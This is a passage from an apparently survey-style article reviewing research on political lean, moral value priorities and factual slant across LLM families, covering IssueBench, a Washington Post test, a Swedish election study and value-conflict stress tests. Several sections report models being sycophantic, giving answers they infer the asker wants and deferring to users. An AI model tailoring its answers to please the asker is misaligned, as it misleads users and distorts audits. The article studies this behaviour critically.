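The reversed statements must also be real opposites. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, reversed questions on 24 political issues. "Was Russia justified" and "was Russia unjustified" can't both be answered "yes". But in their pair on land, one question asks whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and the other asks whether Israelis are, and someone could consistently say "yes" to both. Reversing a statement by adding "not" is also risky, because models handle negation unreliably. But the personality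 results barely changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse items that contained negation, so negation doesn't explain those results.

Researchers would then shuffle the order and labels of the options and ask every question several times. With only one answer per question, they couldn't tell idiosyncrasy from noise. The statements could come from voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) collected 239 statements about concrete policies from such sites in seven European countries.

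The models would pass the first test if their forward and reverse averages were negatively correlated, which would show that they differ more in opinion than in habit. They would pass the second if a model's deviations on, say, immigration and tax predicted its deviations on policing better than other models' deviations did. To find a family signature, researchers would also have to check whether one model's deviations predict those of other models in its family.

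Even then, the "trait" could include an attempt to please the person asking. A model that gives the answers it expects the asker to want will agree with one side's statements and reject the other's, just as a model with a fixed lean would. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* asked models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, 75% of the time they named the option that Democrats prefer. Researchers can't detect this by balancing the wording, so they would have to vary who appears to be asking.

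### Whether stated positions predict behaviour

Even a questionnaire score free of response bias may not predict what a model does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 models said about themselves with how they behaved in four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Some questions were about broad personality traits and others about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game.

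The specific questions predicted behaviour moderately well when the task followed in the same conversation. The average correlation was 0.40 across the three tasks other than implicit bias, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour. The broad personality questions barely predicted behaviour on those tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. On implicit bias, the correlation for the specific questions was −0.59, so models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped responses in the task.

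Much of this link disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models' descriptions of themselves stayed fairly similar between conversations, but their sycophantic behaviour didn't, and apparently depended on the earlier answers being in the same conversation. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between the two overall. Giving the models a character to play made their self-descriptions more stable but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine.

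These correlations compare one model with itself under different settings and system prompts. They don't show whether a model that reports more caution than its competitors also acts more cautiously than they do, as a signature would require. The tasks also weren't political. In the closest political comparison, Barmettler's Swiss one, questionnaire positions didn't predict the models' direction on referendums.

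## Where model families agree and differ on political disputes

Leading models take similar positions on most political issues. Much of the evidence comes from what they write and how they vote rather than how they describe themselves.

### Shared positions

The largest test is IssueBench. Röttger and colleagues collected 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations and kept about 32,100 English ones on political subjects. They grouped similar messages and drew 212 issues from the groups, ranging from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. They also took the roughly 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing and replaced the topic in each with a placeholder. This produced 3,916 templates, with the users' spelling mistakes left in.

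Röttger and colleagues put each issue into each template in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". With 212 issues, three versions and 3,916 templates, there are about 2.49 million prompts. For their own tests, they used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to every prompt. Llama 3.1 70B classified each response as one of the five stances or a refusal. They counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one category.

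With neutral prompts, each of the eight models had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues: it was neutral on 69 and took a side on 111. Some of those positions are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the model also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

The models mostly had the same tendencies. Röttger and colleagues compared each pair using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions of stances to 1 for completely different ones. Averaged over all issues, models of different sizes from the same family were less than 0.01 apart, and the least similar pair was only 0.02 apart. This measure makes small differences look smaller. If one model wrote 58% of its texts for a policy and 42% against, and another did the reverse, their divergence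 would be just under 0.02. Even so, an average that low limits how much opinions can differ by family. The two issues with by far the largest differences were both about Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other models.

These models date from 2024, although Röttger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study, which covered ten models. The method also has a known weakness, since *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) found that prompts written entirely by a language model estimate stance more accurately than templates do.

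Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with US voters on 20 of the issues, using votes from the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposes) to +1 (everyone supports), they were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues they were more extreme than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, while the share of the models' texts that were critical of it was about 50 percentage points higher than the share that were favourable.

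Chen and colleagues found similar agreement when models voted on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They showed the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the rest often contains persuasive language. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with far-right parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Rewording the instructions in the Dutch and Norwegian tests changed some of the smaller models' votes but not this pattern.

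The models' estimated positions were more moderate than their agreement rates suggest. On a cultural scale where higher numbers are more traditional, they scored about 5 to 6 in the Netherlands, while the progressive Dutch parties scored 1 to 2. Part of the mismatch may come from a tendency to vote "for", which raises a model's agreement with whichever parties support the most motions.

Naming a party in the prompt also changed the votes. Most models supported the same motion less often when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, and the drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Llama 2 7B often became more supportive instead, and in Spain it did so whichever party the prompt named. These models are all small or old, so the results are better evidence of a long-standing shared lean than of how today's families compare.

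### What a difference in lean can consist of

A model asked about the death penalty can favour abolishing it, favour keeping it or avoid taking a side. In each case, its answer can include or leave out deterrence, wrongful convictions and the victims' families. Which side a model takes, how often it takes any side and which arguments it mentions can all vary separately, but studies of political slant often combine them.

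Suppose a left-wing answer counts as −1, a right-wing answer as +1 and an answer that takes no side as 0. Then:

average lean = share of answers that take a side × average direction of those answers

Two models can have very different average leans even if both choose the left every time they take a side. A model that sides with the left on 80 questions out of 100 and takes no side on the rest has an average lean of −0.8, while one that sides with the left on 10 and takes no side on the rest has an average lean of −0.1.

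### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for The Washington Post. The Post asked each model 30 political questions through an API, with a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words and a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

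GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. GPT-5.5 gave one right-only answer, which brought its one-sided total to 83%, and Claude and Gemini gave none. These three models therefore differed in how often they gave only one side, but that side was almost always the left.

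Grok is a partial exception. It gave more right-only answers than any other model, including on transgender rights, but it still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones. This differs greatly from the midterm test, where Grok 4.7 chose Republicans. That test used a newer model, web search and a forced choice.

Google and OpenAI told the Post that they couldn't reproduce its results, and Anthropic objected that people don't use Claude this way. The critique *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* tested Anthropic's objection by rerunning the experiment on two of the models and removing restrictions one at a time. The final step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about conquering territory for resources.

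| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 30-word limit matters because it leaves little room for a second side. The instruction not to title "the essay" may also have mattered, possibly because "essay" suggests arguing for one position, but that effect was within the margin of error.

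The gap between the two models remained, though. In the final condition, 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers contained arguments from both sides, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. All of Claude's answers contained arguments from both sides, and 29.5% showed a preference for the left. Counting arguments makes both models look more neutral than they are, especially GPT-5.5. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged these preferences, which is not ideal for comparing those two companies, although the critique's author also checked samples by hand.

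Developers' own figures can be much lower. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that percentage is out of all responses, including those unrelated to politics.

### Slant as readers see it

The Post took its questions from *Measuring Perceived Slant* (2025), a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of the answers' slant.

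*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by xAI's. Readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a later round with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had the strongest left-leaning slant and Gemini was again the exception.

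Readers' ratings of political slant reflect both the side an answer takes and the arguments it leaves out. One of Alibaba's models said that the death penalty should end because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention deterrence or victims' families. Readers rated this answer as left-leaning, but the ratings don't separate the effect of the conclusion from that of the omissions.

Westwood and colleagues also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more ambivalence and more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex". Readers found them less slanted and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A developer can evidently make a model take sides less often with a short instruction. The experiment doesn't show which side the instructed model would choose if it had to.

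Even a balanced answer can omit many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 1,209 Americans vote on one another's statements and grouped the participants by opinion using those votes. They counted an opinion as represented if the people who held it gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for representing them. They found six distinct opinions on gun control, so an answer that represented only two would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, even if about two thirds of participants held one of those two.

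Over 60 questions, the eight models' scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. The scores didn't track political lean or model family in any simple way. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the 15 political questions, which came from Westwood and colleagues' study, even though that study's readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted. It scored second lowest on the other 45 questions, about values and everyday life. DeepSeek's two models scored 0.31 and 0.22 on the political questions, near opposite ends of the ranking.

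### Grok in the Swedish election

The clearest evidence that one model family takes different sides from the others comes from Sweden. Before the September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench to 107 Swedish policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, most of them from voting-advice websites. The study combined the proposals with 77 templates and three framings, and six models wrote about 148,000 texts from the resulting prompts.

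The researchers scored each model's position on each proposal from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favour), then compared the models by correlation and average difference. The correlation between two models is high if they rank the proposals in a similar order, even if one expresses weaker support throughout. The average difference also depends on how strongly they support or oppose each proposal.

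| Model | Proposals with mostly neutral texts | Average correlation with the others | Average difference from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

GPT has the largest average difference but a fairly ordinary correlation, so it differs mainly by being neutral more often. Grok has a much lower correlation than any other model because it favours different proposals. Grok was far more supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 against an average of −0.03 for the other five models. It was also more supportive of deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison.

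GPT was the most neutral model in this test but the most one-sided in the Post's. The tests used different tasks, languages and possibly model versions, any of which could explain the reversal. Within a single test, families may differ most in how readily they take sides, but that readiness can vary a great deal with the task.

Some of the apparent support probably comes from models following instructions. The "neutral" prompts could include a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that complies will write in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal in this condition.

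Two proposals on gender make it possible to estimate the size of this effect, because one would extend legal recognition and the other would reduce it. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Half the difference between these scores gives their political lean, +0.02, and half the sum gives their habit of agreeing with the prompt, +0.81. They tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, which gives a similar habit of +0.73 but a strongly conservative lean of −1.19. These figures are rough because they come from only one pair of proposals, which aren't exact opposites, but a habit of agreeing clearly can't explain Grok's position.

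Comparing the models with parties was less informative. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, with Grok almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarizes this result in its title. However, the researchers coded the parties' positions as 1 or 2 points for or against, never as 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party stood for. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the stance labels, and human coders hadn't finished checking them.

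### Voting advice in Japan

Web search can make model families agree for reasons largely unrelated to their training. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models with web search which party an invented voter should support in Japan's 2026 lower-house election. The 36,300 voter profiles differed in gender, home area and policy views.

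When the voter held a left-wing view, all five models became much more likely to recommend the Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions. Telling a model that the voter opposed amending the constitution raised the party's share of recommendations by 37 to 98 percentage points. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to AI systems having access to the party's website and newspaper, while major Japanese news outlets block them. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in a follow-up.

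The models differed much more when the profile contained no policy view. GPT-5 Mini then refused to recommend a party 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. Each recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in about 5% of its answers, compared with 50% for Grok 4.1 Fast when it searched the web without posts from X.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the two low figures to the refusals, but refusals can't explain all of the gap, because the models also differed in which party they recommended. When GPT-5 Mini did recommend a party, it chose the Liberal Democrats only about 10% of the time (4.6 ÷ 44.7), compared with about 14% for Gemini.

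This still isn't good evidence of family differences. OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini recommended the Liberal Democrats 48% of the time, much closer to Grok's rate than to GPT-5 Mini's. Each model also gave only 216 to 306 answers in this condition.

### When one side has the evidence

A left-right label can mislead when the evidence favours one side. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's questions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* lists climate change, vaccines and tariffs as subjects on which reporting expert opinion can sound liberal in the United States. On such subjects, scoring models on whether they present both sides would penalize accurate answers and reward false balance. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering other territories. In 2024, an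 earlier Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

Hall replies that facts alone don't settle most political questions, because people also have to apply their values. Two people can agree on everything known about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it. Westwood and colleagues say that their questions are mostly of this kind and that readers from both parties saw a slant, so they doubt that readers were mistaking facts for bias. This is convincing for the death penalty but less so for tariffs, where much of the dispute is about economic effects. Democrats' ratings don't settle the matter either, since a Democrat can notice that an accurate answer favours the Democratic position.

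The objection is weaker against comparisons between families, because the evidence is the same for every model. The evidence could explain why most models lean left, but not why GPT-5.5 favored the left in 73% of its answers and Claude in 30% on the same questions. The objection still matters for deciding which of the two models is preferable, because the more one-sided answer to a factual question may be the more accurate one. To find out, researchers would have to separate the questions that evidence can settle from those it can't, then score the first group for accuracy and the second for balance.

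## Moral trade-offs and value priorities

Many political disputes are about which of two good things matters more, such as liberty or safety. Asking a model about each value separately reveals little, because most models endorse both. Two models that each rate honesty and loyalty at 5 out of 5 look identical, even if one would always advise reporting a friend who cheats and the other would always advise keeping quiet. The difference appears only when a question doesn't let the model satisfy both values.

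Rating values separately can still suggest which ones a model prioritises. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, most of which violated a single moral value. In one example of disloyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models judged disloyalty less harshly than Americans did, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient. One possible reason is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for. If so, the low ratings reflect a priority for honesty, but only questions that make models choose between the two could confirm this.

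Moral dilemmas can also reveal a priority that models share. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models from seven developers 90 dilemmas, such as whether to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five. Without further instructions, nine of the ten prioritized avoiding direct harm to a person over reducing total harm.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) compared direct political questions with role-plays. When a role-play made models weigh conflicting loyalties, their answers strongly expressed an average of 5.15 out of ten political traits, compared with 4.42 for direct questions. Commitment to a position also rose, from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, averaged over the whole role-play. Some of that rise comes from the role-play's design, which includes a request for "non-negotiables" and a deadline. A forced choice shows which value a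 model ranks higher, but not how often it would choose without being forced to.

### Conflicts between 3,307 values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated value conflicts on a large scale. They were mainly looking for gaps in the documents that tell models how to behave, but their data also allow a comparison of developers. They proceeded as follows:

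1. They took a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had extracted from real conversations with Claude, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each handled about a third of the pairs. For each pair, the model wrote a user request that set the two values against each other, plus two versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, of which about 300,000 were sufficiently different from one another.
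3. Twelve models answered the requests: five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways of answering, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour). A judge model then matched every answer to one of these descriptions.
5. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

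One request was about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge low-income communities less, a trade-off between social equity and business effectiveness. In their summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

For example, if six models score 5 for social equity and the other six score 2, the average is 3.5 and every score is 1.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 1.5. This is the threshold Zhang and colleagues set for high disagreement. They found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 scenarios and kept 43,960 after removing near-duplicates.

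For these scenarios, Claude 4 Opus listed the values that distinguished each model's answer from the others. The researchers sorted these values into 26 categories and counted how often each category appeared in each model's answers.

| Values | Models that expressed them more often |
|---|---|
| Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity | Claude models |
| Emotional depth, critical thinking | Gemini and Grok |
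| Efficiency, professional and technical excellence | OpenAI models |
| Business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, social equity and justice | No clear family pattern |

Grok's place is uncertain. The paper's introduction groups it with OpenAI's models on efficiency, but the detailed results group it with Gemini on emotional depth.

Individual models could still differ greatly on the values in the last row, with some expressing business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. Both values in the internet-pricing example are in that row, so the example doesn't mean that Claude models generally favour equity and OpenAI models generally favour profit.

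### How far the patterns belong to families

Google and xAI had one model each in the test, so their results can't show a family pattern. The evidence for Anthropic and OpenAI is better, because five models from each developer tended to express the same values.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often pairs of models expressed the same values in the same scenarios. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often did, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely did. Those last two gave the most outlying answers of all 12 models, so comparing them probably exaggerates the usual gap between developers.

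Selecting scenarios by the standard deviation of the models' scores also favours disputes that divide the Claude and OpenAI models, and it can miss positions peculiar to Gemini or Grok. If the five Claude models score 6 and the other seven score 2, the standard deviation is about 2.0 and the scenario is included. If Gemini alone scores 1 and the other 11 score 6, the standard deviation is only about 1.4 and the scenario is excluded.

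Claude's role in the measurement is another problem. The original list of values came from conversations with Claude, so it favours values Claude expresses, and Claude models did most of the judging. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. The prompt for the 0-to-6 scoring also named the model that had written each answer, so the name could have influenced the judge's scores. These problems can't easily explain why OpenAI's models stood out for efficiency, but they make the size of any difference hard to trust.

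Refusals may explain part of Claude's lead on ethical responsibility. Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, and they usually explained their concerns. These explanations are likely to mention ethics, so a high count for ethical responsibility could reflect caution as well as a preference for one value over another.

### Developers' ranks on faults and opinions

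Bosnjakovic's fill-in-the-blank test assigns each option a fixed score before testing, so no judge has to interpret the answers. The five developers with complete data ranked in a similar order across the 14 faults (Kendall's W = 0.527), but not across the three opinion scales (W = 0.289). W compares the spread of the developers' total ranks with the spread that identical rankings would produce. Random rankings would reach at least 0.289 about half the time (p = 0.48).

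The 14 faults overlap. Five are forms of sycophancy, and two are the same false-balance scale run in opposite directions. Merging the five sycophancy rankings into one and counting false balance once leaves nine faults, but the order of the developers stays the same:

| Developer | Average rank, 14 faults | Average rank, nine faults |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.64 | 1.89 |
| OpenAI | 2.29 | 2.33 |
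| Mistral | 2.79 | 2.44 |
| Google | 3.79 | 3.78 |
| Meta | 4.50 | 4.56 |

A rank of 1 means the least of a fault. W falls only slightly, to 0.50, so the overlap doesn't explain the agreement.

Meta's average on false balance was raised by one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without that model, Meta moves from fifth to third on false balance and emotional sycophancy but stays last on moral sycophancy. The overall agreement doesn't depend on Meta. Re-ranking only the other four companies on all 14 faults gives a W of 0.42, while random rankings would average about 0.07.

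A bigger concern is that Bosnjakovic didn't match the models by size. Google's were mostly from its smaller Flash line, while Anthropic's included a flagship. Newer generations also tended to show fewer faults, so a developer's rank depends on which of its models are in the sample.

With only three opinion scales and five developers, W would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant on the test Bosnjakovic used, so even the W of 0.527 found for the faults would not have been significant.

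W also depends on which end of each scale counts as high. The choice is clear for faults, where one end is worse, but optimism about AI and approval of a president have no common direction. Anthropic ranked first on two of the opinion scales and fourth on the other. Reversing that last scale would move Anthropic to second on it and make its rankings look much more consistent.

### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

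Recent models agree on most textbook moral questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them with reasoning switched off or at its minimum.

Agreement on the other 21 scenarios, which Madur describes as close to chance, is low largely because these were selected as the ones on which the models disagreed. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed on each scenario. A 4–1 split leaves six pairs in agreement and a 3–2 split leaves four, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios had only one dissenting model. With reasoning switched on, the average rose to 6.7 pairs.

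Models differ more on everyday conflicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. From 3,272 posts, they chose the 1,000 that had most divided the forum's users. Before seeing each other's answers, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 66% of the posts. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with each of them on about 53%.

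The models differed in how readily they blamed the narrator of a post. GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 79% of posts in one set of debates and 85% in another, compared with about 55% for Claude and about 51% for Gemini. Gemini blamed only the narrator in about a third of posts. GPT-4.1 also appealed more to personal autonomy and boundaries, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and dialogue.

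These may be differences in moral priorities, but they don't establish a family signature. The main comparison included only one model from each developer, and all three are now old. In a further test, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a mix of verdicts similar to GPT-4.1's, so a strong tendency to side with the narrator isn't unique to OpenAI.

Models from the same developer can also disagree. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), an earlier study of seven models, includes a post whose narrator refused to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator, but GPT-4 blamed nobody. Google's PaLM 2 sided with the narrator, while its Gemma 7B blamed both sisters. This is a single post, but overall agreement between the seven models was low.

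The verdicts also depend on how researchers present the dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 posts. Changing a trivial detail or a sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation when the models judge the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

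Changing the structure of the task had the largest effect. The same model reached the same verdict in two structured formats only 67.6% of the time, about as often as Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed with each other in the debate study. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but a gap between two models in one format may not appear in another.

### Manner and opinion

Several of these results concern a model's manner in a dispute (whether it defers to the user, refuses, expresses certainty or changes its mind) rather than its opinions. A very deferential model could argue for lower internet prices when the user cares about equity and for higher ones when the user cares about profit. Such deference could distinguish a model family even if the family has no distinctive opinion on pricing.

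Most of the faults Bosnjakovic examines, including all the forms of sycophancy, concern a model's manner rather than its moral priorities. The distinction isn't always clear, because the faults also include one-sided framing of economic inequality, and what counts as one-sided can be controversial. Still, the clearest agreement between developers' ranks is on faults of manner. The evidence for distinctive moral priorities is thinner and consists mainly of the leniency of OpenAI's models towards disloyalty and the values that separated them from Claude models.

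A model's tone can also distort measurements of its opinions. Khetan and Khetan scored eight models on ten political traits and found them similar on most. The models differed most in moral certainty, with Grok scoring 17.9 out of 20 and Claude 10.0. Grok was also the only model that leaned right on average, though the lean was not statistically significant. But the benchmark appears to count moral certainty as a conservative trait, so a confident tone alone would have moved Grok's score to the right.

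A model's distinctive way of responding to disagreement isn't necessarily stable across debate formats. When the models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most 3% of dilemmas, compared with 28% to 41% for Claude and Gemini. When they answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was the most prone to adopting a verdict it had just seen.

Zhang and colleagues wrote requests that favour one value or the other, which researchers could use to separate a model's opinion from its manner of responding to the user. Suppose model A scores 6 for social equity when the user favours equity and 2 when the user favours profit, while model B scores 4 both times. Both average 4, so they give equity the same priority overall, but only A follows the user. Similar averages among models from the same developer would suggest a shared opinion, while similar gaps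 between the two scores would suggest a shared manner.

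## Contested facts and the country where a model was built

A model can take a side through the facts it reports as well as through the values it puts first. But an unusual answer to a factual-sounding question may be any of the following:

- A factual error contradicts something that the evidence settles. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology, according to Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.
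- A disputed fact has a true answer, but informed people disagree about what it is. Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia. Five said yes and four said no.
- A value dispute phrased as a fact depends on a word that contains a judgement, such as "imperialist". The same nine models all agreed that this word fits American foreign policy.

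A model's errors are evidence of a lean only if they consistently favour one side, as when it invents facts about dissidents but never about officials. Random errors, such as mixed-up names, are evidence only that the model is unreliable.

### Accuracy among American chatbots

In July 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested whether chatbots repeat foreign propaganda. They chose 15 false stories that sources aligned with Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

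NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six American chatbots with web access debunked the propaganda stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

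The company Forum AI reached a much harsher verdict after asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok over 3,100 news questions. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures concerned slant or sourcing.

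The share of the chatbots' statements that were false could be far below 36%. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of such answers will contain at least one error. Multiple-choice questions give a chatbot fewer chances to make a mistake. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news in February 2026, and many scored above 90%. The chatbots did worse in Hindi and when a question contained a slightly mistaken premise.

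Forum AI's accuracy scores were 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Forum AI also judged that Grok tended to slant facts to the right and the other three to the left. Accuracy didn't follow the direction of the slant, since Claude was about as accurate as Grok but scored 32 points below ChatGPT, which also slanted left. The developers' country can't explain these gaps because all four companies are American, though the scores cover only one product from each.

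### How models describe political figures

The best-known evidence that a model's country of origin matters comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026. The study covers 19 models: six from the United States, four from China, three from Russia, two from France, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

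Buyl and colleagues measured models' opinions indirectly. They selected 3,991 politically relevant people born since 1850 who had Wikipedia summaries in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They asked each model to describe each person in every one of these languages it supported, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They then labelled the people with 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and compared the models' average ratings for each tag.

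Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were more favourable to people associated with Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were especially critical of people opposed to China's government. The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and rated people associated with equality and human rights lower, but there were only two of them.

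Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with US models prompted in English. The US models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differ in both prompt language and country of origin, so this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

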